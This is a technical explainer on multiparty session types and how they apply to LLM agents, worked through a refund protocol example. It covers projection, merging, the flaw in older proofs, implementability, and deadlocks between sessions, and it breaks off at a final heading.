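# Session types for AI agents that choose their protocols at run time: protocol conformance and deadlock freedom

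## What a session type promises, and what it assumes

A session type describes a conversation between computer programs by specifying which messages may pass, what kind of content they carry, in which direction they go and in what order. Session types are part of a type system, which a compiler uses to check source code before it runs. Just as ordinary type checking rejects code that passes text to a function expecting a number, session type checking rejects a shop's server that waits for payment while the customer's program is still waiting for the price. If every program in the conversation passes the check, and some further conditions hold, the programs keep to the agreed order and never wait on each other forever.

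Programmers now build some of these participants around large language models. Such a participant may choose the rules of a conversation after it has started, and nobody can type-check a language model. Both are problems for session type theory, which was designed for ordinary programs.

Session types began with interactions between two parties. *Types for Dyadic Interaction* (Honda, 1993) gave each pattern of interaction a type and paired it with a "co-type", in which every send becomes a receive and every receive a send. *Language Primitives and Type Discipline for Structured Communication-Based Programming* (Honda, Vasconcelos and Kubo, 1998) let programmers write a whole series of exchanges between two programs as a single unit, called a session, that a compiler could check. *Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types* (Honda, Yoshida and Carbone, 2008) extended the method to any number of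 participants. Because one participant's type no longer determines all the others when there are more than two, somebody has to write down the whole conversation first.

### The refund protocol

Programs on different machines usually share no memory, so they cooperate by message passing. One program sends data over a channel and another receives it. In most systems, the message joins a queue and the sender continues without waiting. A program that reaches a receive step, however, stops until a message arrives.

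A protocol is the set of rules saying who may send which message to whom, and in what order. A role is a named part in it, which some program plays, and a session is one run of the protocol among a set of participants. The example from here on is a refund with three roles: a customer C, a merchant M and an approver A. C sends M a request. M asks A. A answers "approve" or "deny", and M then sends C a refund or a refusal accordingly. In the arrow notation of the session-type literature, with the content of the messages left out, it looks like this:

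```
C → M : request .
M → A : ask .
A → M : { approve . M → C : refund  . end,
          deny    . M → C : refusal . end }
```

The dot means "and then", and the braces hold alternatives. The whole expression is a global type, which describes the protocol for all roles at once. Each role carries out only part of it. C sends a request to M and then receives either a refund or a refusal. C never exchanges messages with A and can be implemented without any knowledge of A. A receives a question and sends back one of two answers. Each role's part is its local type, which a procedure called projection computes from the global type.

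Suppose separate teams write the three programs, and M's team believes the customer's request also reaches the approver. Their program receives the request and waits for A's decision, while A waits for M's question and C waits for M. None of the three will ever take another step, even though no program has crashed and no machine has failed. This is a deadlock, a state in which participants still have steps to take but each waits for a message that will never come.

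Ordinary type checkers do not catch this. They will accept a function that creates a private channel, waits for a number to arrive on it, and adds that number to its argument, even though no other program can send anything on that channel. Testing is not reliable either, because many such faults appear only when messages arrive in an unlucky order. Pérez's lecture slides, *Type-based Communication Correctness in Multi-agent Systems* (2018), cite a study of 104 concurrency bugs in large data-centre systems, some of which a single badly timed message could trigger. Agents built on language models can also deadlock. In *DPBench* (2026), agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and competing for shared resources deadlocked in about 90% of runs under one protocol, and in almost none when they could first exchange three rounds of messages.

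### What the check promises

A static check reads the source code before the program runs and follows every path the program could take. For M, it confirms that the code asks A after receiving a request, can handle both "approve" and "deny", and sends C the right message in each case. A single check covers every later run.

At run time, a program called a monitor sits at a participant's boundary and compares each message that passes with the participant's local type. Its great advantage is that it needs no access to the participant's code. But it checks only the current run, and although it can block a wrong message, it cannot make a participant send a missing one, so a monitor on A cannot help if A never answers.

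Session types in their original form are a static method that gives two guarantees. The first is conformance, also called session fidelity: each participant sends and accepts only what its local type allows, in the order the type specifies. In the refund protocol, M never sends a refund before A has approved it. Conformance also means that the receiver has code to handle every message that arrives, so M cannot offer store credit to a customer program that handles only a refund or a refusal. Honda and colleagues listed this property separately in 2008, as communication safety.

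The other promise is deadlock freedom, which Yoshida and Gheri describe in *A Very Gentle Introduction to Multiparty Session Types* as follows: at any moment, either every participant has finished or some participant can take a further step. The wrongly written merchant above fails its check because its code tries to receive from A where its local type requires it to send, so the check finds the fault before any customer makes a request.

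Honda, Yoshida and Carbone promised freedom from deadlock only within a single session, so a merchant program that takes part in a refund session and a stock-checking session at once can still deadlock across the two. The promise also doesn't cover liveness, the property that something awaited eventually happens. In a variant where A may keep asking M for more details, and M sends C a "still pending" message each time, the conversation can continue forever without C getting an answer. It never deadlocks, because there is always a next step. Pérez therefore lists termination as a separate desirable property of a protocol, alongside fidelity, safety and progress.

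And the promise concerns the order and type of messages, with no bearing on whether A was right to approve.

### What the check takes for granted

Both promises depend on three assumptions. These were reasonable enough in the settings for which researchers first developed session types that programmers could mostly forget about them.

All parties must follow the same protocol, and somebody must have fixed it before the run. Honda and colleagues described the 2008 method as designing the global type first, then having a team write one program per participant and check each against its own part as they go. The number of participants must be fixed too. Deniélou and Yoshida write in *Dynamic Multirole Session Types* that the multiparty guarantee holds as long as this number is fixed when the session starts, a restriction they set out to lift. Without a shared protocol, a session can get stuck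 even though every check succeeded. Suppose M's owner adds a step in which M requests a receipt from C before consulting A. M passes its check against the new version, and C passes against the old one. At run time, C receives a request it has no code for, and M is left waiting for the receipt.

Every participant must also have passed a check against its role. Yoshida and Gheri present the result that if every participant conforms to its local type, the network conforms to the global type. The result gives no partial guarantee when only some participants have been checked. If M is unchecked, it may send the refund without asking anybody. If A is unchecked, it may answer "see my comment on the ticket", which fits neither of the branches in M's code. In both cases C's program still sends one request and then waits, as its local type requires, but it can no longer rely on the others to do their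 part.

The last premise is that the participants and the network keep working. In the 2008 model, sent messages go into a queue, sending never blocks, and two messages from the same sender on the same channel arrive in the order they were sent. The intended transport is something like TCP, the internet's standard means of delivering data in order. The model has rules for sending, receiving, branching and starting a session, but none for a message being lost or a program halting partway. So if A's machine loses power just after M's question arrives, M waits forever. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem doesn't cover such failures.

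### Where a language model fits

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text one fragment at a time. It chooses each fragment using probabilities computed from the text so far and from its weights, which are billions of learned numbers. An LLM agent is a program in which such a model decides which messages to send or which tools to call. A tool is a function that the surrounding program offers to the model, and the model calls it by writing a request in a set format. An LLM agent playing the merchant might have tools named ask_approver, send_refund and send_refusal.

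To check M against its local type, a compiler needs code that contains M's sends and receives, but a model's weights contain no such code. Whether the model calls send_refund before ask_approver depends on its weights and its entire input, including whatever the customer has typed. The usual remedy is to tell the model in its instructions to ask first. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), a Python library for such agents, starts from the observation that this rule is only as reliable as the model's compliance with it, and that simulated customers in a hurry could get some models to break it. Sikaroudi concludes that because the model cannot be type-checked, its side of the protocol must be enforced at run time.

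A checker can, however, verify the code around the model. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) treats each call to a model as a sealed function with known input and output types. In the approver, for example, ordinary code passes M's question to a model, gets back true or false, and sends "approve" or "deny" to match. Without knowing anything about the model, a checker can confirm that this program answers each question once, with one of the two permitted answers. It cannot confirm that the answer is sensible or that the call to the model will return. Bollig and colleagues leave stale and non-returning calls to future work.

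Whether a program can still be checked in the old way depends on how much of the conversation the programmer hands over to the model. A merchant program can be checked if it follows the protocol in ordinary code and calls a model only to phrase the refusal politely, but not if it gives the model all three tools at every turn. The programmer can also let the model choose, but only among the steps that are legal at that moment. *Strabo* (2026) describes an adapter, a layer of ordinary code around the agent, that holds the protocol and the agent's role and returns the actions the agent may currently perform. Sikaroudi's library offers the model only the tools that are legal in the current state. In its example, a refund agent, the model must verify the customer's identity before it can propose a refund, and once it has proposed one, only a human approver can move the session on.

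All this assumes that whoever does the checking has access to the surrounding code. To a customer's program dealing with another company's merchant agent, the merchant is a black box, because the program has access to the merchant's messages but not to its code or reasoning.

### Choices made while running

Session types assume a fixed protocol, and an agent that "chooses at run time" often still meets that assumption. The phrase covers three different things.

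Session type theory has always allowed a participant to choose a branch within a protocol. For example, A answers "approve" or "deny", and nobody knows which before the run. The type lists both options, gives the choice to A, and requires M to have code for either. C receives nothing from A but learns the outcome from the message M sends. In the language of Bollig and colleagues, every branch and loop has an explicit owner, the one participant who decides it, and a model's output may determine the decision. All three premises still hold whether the choice comes from a model, a person or a coin toss.

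Selecting a protocol from a known set comes closer to breaking the assumptions of session types. Suppose the merchant has two refund protocols, the one above and a shorter one for small sums that doesn't involve A. Programmers wrote both in advance, and a compiler can check every participant against both, but an LLM agent chooses between them at run time, after reading the request. If M selects the short protocol when A's program has already joined a session of the long one, A waits for a question that never arrives.

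Writing or negotiating a new protocol is the most extreme case, because no participant can have been checked in advance against a role that did not yet exist. Suppose a customer wants to return a damaged piano. The refund needs an inspector and a carrier, and no stored protocol has roles for them, so a model writes a new one. A load-time check is still possible, after the protocol exists and before its first message. Bollig and colleagues built such a check into their system, ZipperGen, which runs a model-written workflow only if a validator accepts it.

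That works when one party controls all the participants. Agents that belong to different owners have to agree on the new rules, and designers of agent communication standards are preparing for this. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) regards schema negotiation, in which agents agree on data formats at run time, as a central component of agent-to-agent protocols, and names ANP and Agora as standards whose schemas can evolve. A schema defines the format of a refund request, but does not by itself determine whether the merchant must hear from the approver before paying. Even if two agents accept the same written rule about that, they can still build different programs from it.

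## How one global protocol becomes checked local programs

Session type theory keeps separate teams from building incompatible programs by computing each program's part from one shared description. With two parties, this is almost trivial because either party's part determines the other's.

### Two parties

Suppose the customer's program has to log in to the merchant's server before it can ask for a refund. The login exchange with which van den Heuvel (2024), in *Correctly Communicating Software*, introduces session types would do for this. The server's end of the channel has this type:

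```
μX . & { login . ?(int) . ⊕ { success . end,
                              failure . X },
         quit  . end }
```

The sign & means that the server offers alternatives and the other side chooses one by sending its label. After "login", the server receives an integer, ?(int), and then makes its own choice, ⊕, between "success" and "failure". The μX at the front marks a place in the type, and the X after "failure" jumps back to it, so the customer can try again. After "success" or "quit", the session ends.

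The customer's end has the dual type, Honda's "co-type", in which offers and choices change places as well as sends and receives, while loops and endings stay as they are:

```
μX . ⊕ { login . !(int) . & { success . end,
                              failure . X },
         quit  . end }
```

Here !(int) means sending an integer. At each point, one program is about to send and the other is ready to receive, with code for every label the sender may choose. After each message, both types shrink by one step and remain dual. So two programs with a single channel between them can never both be waiting for a message, and neither can receive one it has no code for.

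The argument depends on linearity, which requires a program to use its end of the channel exactly as the type prescribes. The program may not skip a step, repeat one or stop early, and no two programs may hold the same end at once. If the merchant's server gave copies of its end to two threads, one thread might take the label "login" and the other the integer, and neither would be following the type. The type checker therefore keeps a table of the channel ends a program holds, with the steps that remain for each. Every send or receive in the code removes a step, and the checker lets the program stop only when every entry has reached `end`. A program may hand its end to another program mid-conversation, but the checker then removes that entry from the first program's table, and the first program can't use the end again.

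### From pairs to a global type

With three parties, dual pairs no longer prevent deadlock. Suppose that in a refund, C waits for a quote from M and then sends the details to A. A waits for the details and then sends the verdict to M, and M waits for the verdict and then sends the quote to C. Every send has a matching receive, and any two of the programs are dual when looked at alone, but all three begin by waiting, so no message is ever sent. *Less is More Revisited* (Hou, Yoshida and Kuhn, 2026) gives a similar example of three roles whose sends and receives all have partners but come in the wrong order.

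Nobody can write this circular refund as a global type, because the notation puts each send and its receive together in a single step. One of the three messages would have to come first, and its sender would already be waiting for another. In Hou and colleagues' version, a global type has only four constructs:

```
p → q : { m1 . G1, m2 . G2, … }   p sends q one of these messages,
                                  and the matching G follows
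μt . G                            start of a loop
t                                 jump back to the start
end                               end of the protocol
```

The messages in one choice need different labels, a role may not send to itself, and a loop must contain at least one message.

### Projecting the refund protocol

The refund protocol is already written in this notation. C sends M a request, M asks A, and after A replies "approve" or "deny", M sends C a refund or a refusal.

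Projection goes through the global type from front to back, once for each role. At a message p → q, it gives the sender's local type a choice of messages to send and the receiver's an offer of messages to receive. It leaves the message out of every other role's local type and merges that role's parts in the different branches into one. A loop stays a loop for the roles that take part in it and normally becomes `end` for the rest.

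In a local type, each step also names the partner. `M ⊕ { … }` means "send M one of these", `M & { … }` means "receive one of these from M", and the braces are omitted when there is only one message.

A has no part in the customer's request, so its local type begins with M's question. A then chooses an answer, and neither branch involves it any further:

```
A :  M & ask . M ⊕ { approve . end, deny . end }
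```

M takes part in every message, so its local type is simply the whole protocol from its own side:

```
M :  C & request . A ⊕ ask .
     A & { approve . C ⊕ refund  . end,
           deny    . C ⊕ refusal . end }
```

C's is the interesting case. It sends the request, and the next two messages disappear, including the one in which A makes its choice. In the "approve" branch C's remaining part is `M & refund . end`, and in the "deny" branch it is `M & refusal . end`. But C has received nothing that distinguishes the branches, so its program can't run one piece of code after an approval and another after a denial. It needs a single step that is right in both cases, and merging produces one:

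```
C :  M ⊕ request . M & { refund . end, refusal . end }
```

C now waits for either message, and the label that arrives is how it learns of A's decision.

Two offers from the same sender merge into one offer with all the labels of both. If a label occurs in both, its content must have the same type in each, and whatever follows must merge as well. Two choices of what to send merge only if they list the same labels, since the role can't know which list applies. `end` merges only with `end`. For any other combination, such as a receive from M in one branch and a receive from A in the other, the merge is undefined and projection fails.

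This is full merging, which Yoshida and colleagues introduced after the 2008 paper. Honda, Yoshida and Carbone had allowed only plain merging, in which an uninvolved role must have the identical part in every branch. The refund protocol fails under their rule because "refund" and "refusal" are different labels. A designer could get round this by having M send C a single message, "result", whose content is yes or no. But the type would then no longer distinguish the two outcomes, so type checking couldn't verify that C's program handles both.

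### A protocol that projection rejects

Now suppose M's owner sees no point in writing to customers whose refund has failed:

```
C → M : request .
M → A : ask .
A → M : { approve . M → C : refund . end,
          deny    . end }
```

A's local type is unchanged, and M's loses only its last step after a denial. For C, projection must merge `M & refund . end` with `end`. That merge is undefined, so projection rejects the protocol before anyone writes a program.

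The fault is real, because no program for C is right after both of A's answers. If C's program waits for the refund, then after a denial A and M finish and C waits forever. If it doesn't wait, then after an approval M sends a refund that nobody receives. C has to behave differently in the two cases but can't know which answer A gave. Putting the refusal back repairs the protocol, as would any other message from M telling C that no refund is coming.

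Loops raise the same problem. In the variant where A may keep asking M for more details, M has to send C a "still pending" message each time. Without it, C's part in the repeating branch would be a bare jump `t`, which does not merge with waiting for a refund. With it, C's type after the request is

```
μt . M & { pending . t, refund . end, refusal . end }
```

and projection succeeds.

### Checking a program against its local type

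A checker compares each program with its local type separately. For M, it goes through the code with the type beside it and crosses off steps. Below, the code is on the left, and on the right is what remains of M's type after each line:

```
receive request from C      A ⊕ ask . A & { approve . …, deny . … }
send ask to A               A & { approve . …, deny . … }
receive answer from A
   if approve               C ⊕ refund . end
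      send refund to C      end
   if deny                  C ⊕ refusal . end
      send refusal to C     end
```

When a program receives a message, it must handle every label its type lists, and when it sends one, it must use a label the type permits. If it branches on a test of its own, both branches must fit the same remaining type. A checker can therefore accept the approver that consults a language model, because "approve" and "deny" both fit `M ⊕ { approve, deny }`. Subtyping rules also let a program accept more messages than its type lists, or never send some that the type permits.

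The check on M uses only M's code and local type, not the code of C or A. Three companies could therefore each check their own program while sharing only the protocol.

### The theorems and their premises

Hou and colleagues prove the standard results for synchronous communication, in which a message is sent and received in a single step. Communication safety has the weakest premises of these results. If each session has a global type that projects onto all its roles, and every program in the system passes the check against those projections, then no program ever receives a message it has no code for. This holds however many sessions a program takes part in at once.

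Conformance has two parts. First, if programs that pass the check take a step, they still pass it afterwards, against a global type that the original one can reach by its own steps, so they never leave the protocol. Second, whenever the global type can take a step, the programs can carry out at least one of the steps it allows. Hou and colleagues use the name "session fidelity" only for the second part, which also requires a single session, a separate program for each role, and no program that repeats itself without sending or receiving.

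Under the same premises, they prove deadlock freedom and a weak property they call liveness, which means that every pending send or receive always has some possible continuation in which it goes through. The customer in the "still pending" loop has this property because another message can always arrive, even though the answer may never come.

The extra premises exclude programs that the checker would otherwise accept. Suppose one program plays both M and A, as an LLM agent with two jobs might. As A, it could wait for the question that it would send only later, as M. Each role's steps are in the right order, so the checker would accept the program even though it deadlocks. A program that only calls itself forever would also pass the check against any type, because it never reaches a send or receive that could be wrong. With more than one session, programs can also deadlock across sessions.

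The refund protocol shows why the theorems hold. At the start, each program fits its projection of the global type. When M sends "ask", M's type loses a send, A's loses a receive, and the global type loses the line `M → A : ask`. The programs now fit the projections of the shorter global type, so the same argument applies to the next message. At every point in a run, then, some global type describes the rest of the conversation. If it is `end`, every program has finished. Otherwise it begins with some message p → q, for which p's type has a send and q's has a receive that lists every label p may choose. That step is available, so the programs are not deadlocked, and q has code for whichever label arrives. The global type doesn't fix the order of unrelated messages, so if the roles p, q, r and u are all different, r → u may happen before p → q even when the global type lists it later.

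In *An Automata-theoretic Basis for Specification and Type Checking of Multiparty Protocols*, Stutz and D'Osualdo (2025) prove corresponding results for messages that wait in queues. Their progress theorem also assumes a single session with a separate process for each participant. Queues make another error possible, in which a session ends while a message is still unread, and the type system rules this out as well.

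### The flaw in the older proofs

The programs can "fit" the remaining global type after a step without matching its projections exactly. Suppose A has just approved the refund. The remaining global type is `M → C : refund . end`, and its projection onto C is `M & refund . end`. But C has not received a message yet, so its program is still waiting with `M & { refund, refusal }`. This mismatch is not an error, so a proof needs a looser relation between the local types and the global type, one that holds at the start and after every step.

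Several published proofs relied on a property called consistency. It requires that for any two roles, the parts of their local types that concern each other be dual, which carries the two-party idea over to every pair. Plain merging guarantees consistency, so the proof of 2008 is correct. Full merging does not, as another version of the refund shows:

```
C → M : { request  . M → A : ask    . A → C : decision . end,
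          withdraw . M → A : cancel . end }
```

C tells M that it wants a refund or that it is withdrawing, and M passes this on to A. If C asked for a refund, A sends its decision directly to C. All three projections exist, and programs that follow them run without trouble. But no pair of dual types describes the messages between C and A alone, because A sends a decision in one branch and nothing in the other, and messages that each of them exchanged with M determine the branch. Hou and colleagues' counterexample has this shape, and so does the version of the web login protocol OAuth 2.0 that they use throughout their paper.

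Scalas and Yoshida reported the flaw in 2019, about ten years after multiparty session types appeared. Hou and colleagues list five works with proofs that fail for this reason, two of which explicitly claimed that full merging yields consistent types. The proofs were wrong, but the theorem was true and the projection procedure was correct. Later papers still cited the finding as evidence that full merging, or even the use of global types in general, was unsound. Hou and colleagues wrote partly to correct that impression.

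Scalas and Yoshida's remedy was to do without global types. Their method takes the local types as given and uses a model checker, a program that exhaustively searches the states those types can jointly reach. The method accepts some well-behaved systems that no global type describes. However, it takes more computation, and when message queues are unbounded, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system is well-behaved.

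Yoshida and Hou restored the other route with a relation called association, which earlier work on crashing participants had introduced. Hou, Yoshida and Kuhn extended it to a fuller language. Association requires only that each role's remaining type be a safe substitute for the projection of the remaining global type. For example, C's offer to take a refund or a refusal is a safe substitute for an offer to take only a refund, because it handles everything the narrower offer does. Association still holds after each step, so the safety proof works with full merging. They also found that the 2019 paper's definition of liveness wrongly counted a lone program sending a message to nobody as live.

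### Which protocols can be implemented at all

Even with correct proofs, merging still fails on some protocols that programs could follow, because it works on the text of a protocol branch by branch. *Complete Multiparty Session Type Projection with Automata* (Li, Stutz and colleagues, 2023) replaces merging with a method that accepts a protocol exactly when an implementation exists.

The method first treats the global type as a state machine, whose states are the possible positions in a conversation and whose transitions are the messages. For each role, it erases the messages that do not involve that role, then groups together the positions the role cannot tell apart. For example, after C sends its request, it cannot tell whether M has asked yet, whether A has answered, or what the answer was, so all these positions form one state of C's machine. The result is a candidate program for each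 role, and two conditions determine whether the candidates work together.

One condition is that a role may send a message in a state only if the protocol allows that message from every position grouped in that state. Suppose C had to send M "thanks" after an approval and "appeal" after a denial, without having heard from anyone. C's state would contain positions after both answers, so each message would be wrong after one of the answers.

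The other condition concerns receiving from different senders. Suppose that M writes to C before A does if the request is approved, that A writes before M does if it is denied, and that all these notes look the same. C would have to infer the decision from the order of arrival. But A can send its note without waiting for M's, and a message from one sender can overtake a message from another. The protocol becomes implementable if it requires C to confirm the first note to the second sender, and the second sender to wait for that confirmation before writing.

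Li and colleagues prove that a protocol is implementable exactly when both conditions hold, provided that a single role makes the choice at each branching point. When a condition fails, their proof gives a sequence of messages that leads to the fault. In one protocol that earlier methods could not project, one role is never told which branch is running. It can work this out by counting the messages it receives, since an odd number means one branch and an even number the other. Its machine has to jump back and forth between the branches, and a method that follows the protocol's written structure never produces such jumps.

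The prototype is about 700 lines of Python. It took about a millisecond or less on most of the test protocols and 71.5 milliseconds on the slowest, which has 13 roles. The incomplete method it was compared with ran at similar speeds but failed on four implementable protocols. Checks this fast could easily run after a protocol is written and before its first message is sent. The worst case is much slower, since for some protocols one role's machine grows exponentially.

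The new method also accepts the refund protocol in which M stays silent after a denial. Li and colleagues discuss a protocol of the same shape and count it as implementable. After the request, C's machine is in a state where C may stop but may also still receive a refund, so C counts as finished if the refund never comes. Stutz and D'Osualdo call this a soft deadlock, meaning that no participant can take a step and at least one is still listening. They consider it harmless for a server that listens for requests indefinitely, but not for embedded systems in which every participant has to stop. A customer whose program does nothing else until it has an answer would wait forever, which merging ruled out. Their version of the method lets the designer exclude soft deadlocks too, by testing whether every role's machine stops only in states with no further transitions. Loops can also leave C waiting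 forever. If A keeps asking M for details and M sends C no "still pending" messages, C may never receive anything, but the automata method accepts the protocol because there is always a next step.

Stutz and D'Osualdo also show that if a branching point can have more than one possible sender, no algorithm can decide for every protocol whether an implementation exists. Designers of agent systems might well want such a branching point, for example to let C withdraw its request at the same point at which A may answer. Whoever sends first would then decide the branch. A particular protocol of this kind may still be implementable, and somebody may be able to prove it by hand.

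### Protocols with amounts in them

The methods described so far treat messages as labels, but real protocols also have rules about content, such as that the refund must not exceed the amount A approved. *Characterizing Implementability of Global Protocols with Infinite States and Data* (Li, Stutz and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) extends the question of implementability to such rules. If M pays the refund, it can obey this rule because A has sent it the amount. If a separate payment service pays and M has told it only to go ahead, the service cannot obey the rule, even if the messages are in the correct order.

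In their example, two bidders split the price of a book. The seller tells only the first bidder the price. The two then exchange rising bids, and when the bids together exceed the price, the first bidder tells the seller that they have a deal. If the protocol gave that last message to the second bidder instead, nobody could implement it, because the second bidder never learns the price. The contents of messages can also make a protocol implementable. If the rules allow only even numbers in one branch and only odd numbers in the other, a role that wasn't told which branch was chosen may be able to infer it from a number it receives.

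With unlimited data, whether a global protocol can be implemented is undecidable in general. Li and colleagues reduce the question to logical formulas, and their algorithm is as complete as the solver that handles those formulas. For finite protocols that list all their states, they show that the problem is in co-NP, so if a protocol cannot be implemented, there is evidence of this that a program can check quickly. This improves on the 2023 paper's bound for ordinary global types. *Global Protocols under Rendezvous Synchrony* (2026) studies networks in which sender and receiver must synchronize on each message, and *Implementability of Global Distributed Protocols modulo Network Architectures* (2026) makes the network architecture part of the problem.

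### Proofs that a computer has checked

After the errors that Scalas and Yoshida found, several groups wrote out the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step mechanically. Hou and colleagues survey this work. In 2021, Castro-Perez and colleagues verified that global and local types allow the same runs, as part of Zooid, a small language for certified programs. In 2025, Ekici, Kamegai and Yoshida verified that programs still pass the check after each step and can always continue. Jacobs and colleagues verified deadlock freedom for a functional language with multiparty sessions. All these proofs use plain merging or something stricter, so they don't apply to the refund protocol, which has separate "refund" and "refusal" messages.

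In 2025, Li and Wies used the automata approach and formalised the exact conditions for implementability in Rocq. While doing so, they found a subtle problem in the theory's definition of infinite runs, and they showed that the conditions extend to protocols with infinitely many participants. Their proof covers the step from the global protocol to the local machines. Hou and colleagues have a paper proof for the type system with full merging, which covers the further step from local types to programs, and they plan to have a computer check it.

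## Deadlocks between conversations that each pass the check

Hou and colleagues' deadlock theorem covers only a single session, so programs that take part in several sessions at once can pass every check and still wait on each other forever.

Suppose two merchants, M1 and M2, sell the same goods, and each asks the other about stock before answering a customer. M1's customer is C1 and M2's is C2, so there are two sessions with three roles each:

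```
session 1:  C1 → M1 : order . M1 → M2 : ask .
            M2 → M1 : stock . M1 → C1 : answer . end

session 2:  C2 → M2 : order . M2 → M1 : ask .
            M1 → M2 : stock . M2 → C2 : answer . end
```

Both protocols project without trouble. Each merchant has a part in both sessions, and its programmers decided that it should finish with its own customer first:

```
M1                               M2
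1: receive order from C1         2: receive order from C2
1: send ask to M2                2: send ask to M1
1: receive stock from M2         2: receive stock from M1
1: send answer to C1             2: send answer to C2
2: receive ask from M2           1: receive ask from M1
2: send stock to M2              1: send stock to M1
```

The type checker examines each session separately. M1 passes because its steps are in the right order within session 1 and within session 2, and M2 passes for the same reason. But once both customers have ordered, M1 waits for "stock" from M2, which M2 will send only after it gets a reply from M1. Both questions stay unread in their queues, and neither customer gets an answer.

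The fault is the order in which M1's code switches between sessions, which neither type describes. *Comparing Deadlock-Free Session Typed Processes* (2015) explains that interleaving adds causal dependencies that the session types leave out. In *Global Progress for Dynamically Interleaved Multiparty Sessions*, Coppo, Dezani-Ciancaglini and colleagues (2014) give a smaller pair of programs with the same fault and point out that the 2008 type system accepts them.

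Tests can easily miss this deadlock too. Suppose an idle merchant takes whichever message comes first. Then everything works while only one customer is writing. The merchants get stuck only if each has taken its own customer's order before the other merchant's question arrives.

### Why agents are exposed to this

An LLM agent that handles many tasks and passes parts of them to other agents is in the same position as the merchants. If the program around the model offers "ask another agent" as a tool and waits for each tool call to return, every such call is a blocking receive in the middle of another conversation. The bug study that Pérez cites found that concurrency bugs in data-centre systems persist where several protocols run at once, including background protocols that users never see.

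One way to avoid the deadlock is to run a separate copy of the agent for each task, which is how the standard theory models servers. Fowler and Hu (2026) point out in *Speak Now* that this guarantees deadlock freedom only if the copies are fully independent. Copies of M1 that sell from the same shelf have to coordinate on what is left, and any such coordination, whether through further sessions or outside the type system, can bring the deadlock back.

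### Limiting who may connect to whom

A blunt remedy is to allow only one active session at a time, which *Prioritise the Best Variation* (2021) attributes to Dezani and colleagues. EnsembleS, a language for programs that adapt while running, similarly limits each program to one session. Under this rule, M1 could not join M2's session until its own had ended.

A less drastic restriction comes from logic. In 2010 Caires and Pfenning showed that session types can be read as propositions of linear logic, and programs as proofs. A proof in linear logic must use each assumption exactly once, much as a program must use its end of a channel exactly as prescribed. Wadler's 2012 version, Classical Processes, has a single rule for running two programs side by side and connecting them. It corresponds to the logical rule known as cut, which joins two proofs through one shared proposition. Van den Heuvel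 and Pérez (2024) explain in *A Gentle Overview of Asynchronous Session-based Concurrency* that this rule prevents deadlock because any two programs it joins share at most one channel.

Programs composed this way form a tree, with exactly one path of channels between any two of them. A circular wait would have to follow the channels back to its start, which in a tree is possible only by going back over the same channel. The programs at both ends of that channel would then be waiting for each other on it, which duality rules out.

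M1 and M2 share two channels, one for each session, so the rule rejects them. One repair is to split M2 into a program that serves C2 and another that only answers M1's questions about stock. The connections now form a tree, and the deadlock is gone. But the two halves of M2 can no longer exchange records of what they have sold, because a channel between them would create a loop through M1.

The tree rule also rejects some safe networks. Van den Heuvel and Pérez give the example of three schedulers in a ring, each with a worker. The first scheduler signals its neighbour before it listens for anything, so the signals travel round the ring and every process finishes. The rule still forbids this network because the ring is a loop.

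Loops are less of a problem inside a multiparty session, because the global type puts the messages in order. *Fair Termination of Multiparty Sessions* (2022) uses a rule modelled on cut to connect programs, and allows cyclic connections within each session. The merchants' designers could therefore write one protocol for M1, M2 and both customers, and the circular version would have no global type, but they would have to know beforehand that the two orders would overlap. Designers cannot always break a multiparty session into two-party channels, however. *Concerto Grosso for Sessions* (2023) gives a protocol that cannot be split this way, in which one role sends a third role a message only if a choice between the others went a certain way.

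### Numbering the messages

Another method keeps the loops and checks the order of waiting directly. The idea is Kobayashi's, and Dardha and Gay brought it into the session types based on linear logic, as *Deadlock Freedom for Asynchronous and Cyclic Process Networks* (2021) recounts. Each message in a type gets a number, its priority. In van den Heuvel and Pérez's version, the numbers obey three laws:

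1. Whatever follows a send on the same channel, and any channel sent along with the message, must have a higher number than the send.
2. If a program has to receive one message before it gets to another step, the message it waits for must have the lower number.
3. The sender and the receiver must give a message the same number.

The numbers therefore rise along every chain of waiting, and a chain that returned to its start would need a number higher than itself.

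To apply this to the merchants, we treat each session as two channels, one between merchant and customer and one between the two merchants. Let s1 be the number of "stock" in session 1 and s2 its number in session 2. M1 must receive "stock" in session 1 before it can send it in session 2, so s1 < s2. M2 must receive "stock" in session 2 before it can send it in session 1, so s2 < s1. No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions, so the checker rejects the programs.

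The contradiction also suggests a repair, since removing either condition is enough. Suppose M2 answers M1's question before it waits for its own:

```
M2   2: receive order from C2
     2: send ask to M1
     1: receive ask from M1
     1: send stock to M1
     2: receive stock from M1
     2: send answer to C2
```

With M1 unchanged, these numbers satisfy all three laws:

| | order | ask | stock | answer |
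|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Session 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

M2 now sends a message numbered 4 before it receives one numbered 2. The laws allow this because sending never blocks. If M2 had to wait until M1 read its question, the repaired programs would deadlock too, since M1 reads that question only after receiving "stock" from M2. *Asynchronous Session-Based Concurrency* (2021), a longer treatment of the method, notes that non-blocking sends make priorities simpler to manage.

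Priorities accept every program that the tree rule accepts and some that it rejects, including the ring of schedulers. But they guarantee only that the fixed order of steps contains no circle. The repaired M2 still reads its own customer's order first, so C1 gets no answer until C2 places an order.

### Ordering whole services

Coppo and colleagues designed their analysis for multiparty sessions. It tracks dependencies between services, the names under which programs start sessions, and does not number individual messages. Service a comes before service b if some program must receive a message in a session of a before it can act in a session of b. The analysis collects these dependencies from all the programs and looks for loops. M1 puts the service of session 1 before that of session 2 and M2 does the opposite, which creates a loop, so the analysis rejects the pair.

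The analysis would also reject the merchants' code if they had started both sessions under one service name, because that service would have to come before itself. A rule this strict would exclude a lot of harmless code, so the analysis allows exceptions. The main exception is for nested sessions, where a program starts an inner session and completes it before returning to the outer one, as with a function call. Two clients may even call the same two services in opposite orders, provided the services do not depend on each other.

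Someone has to choose the ordinary rule or one of the exceptions for each service. Trying all combinations takes exponential time, but *Inference of Global Progress Properties for Dynamically Interleaved Multiparty Sessions* (Coppo, Dezani-Ciancaglini and colleagues, 2013) gives an algorithm that works out the choices in one pass over the code. Newer systems still use this kind of add-on analysis. For example, *Fault-Tolerant Multiparty Session Types with Global Escape Loops* (2025) assumes one to exclude deadlocks between sessions.

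### Programs that never wait in the middle of a task

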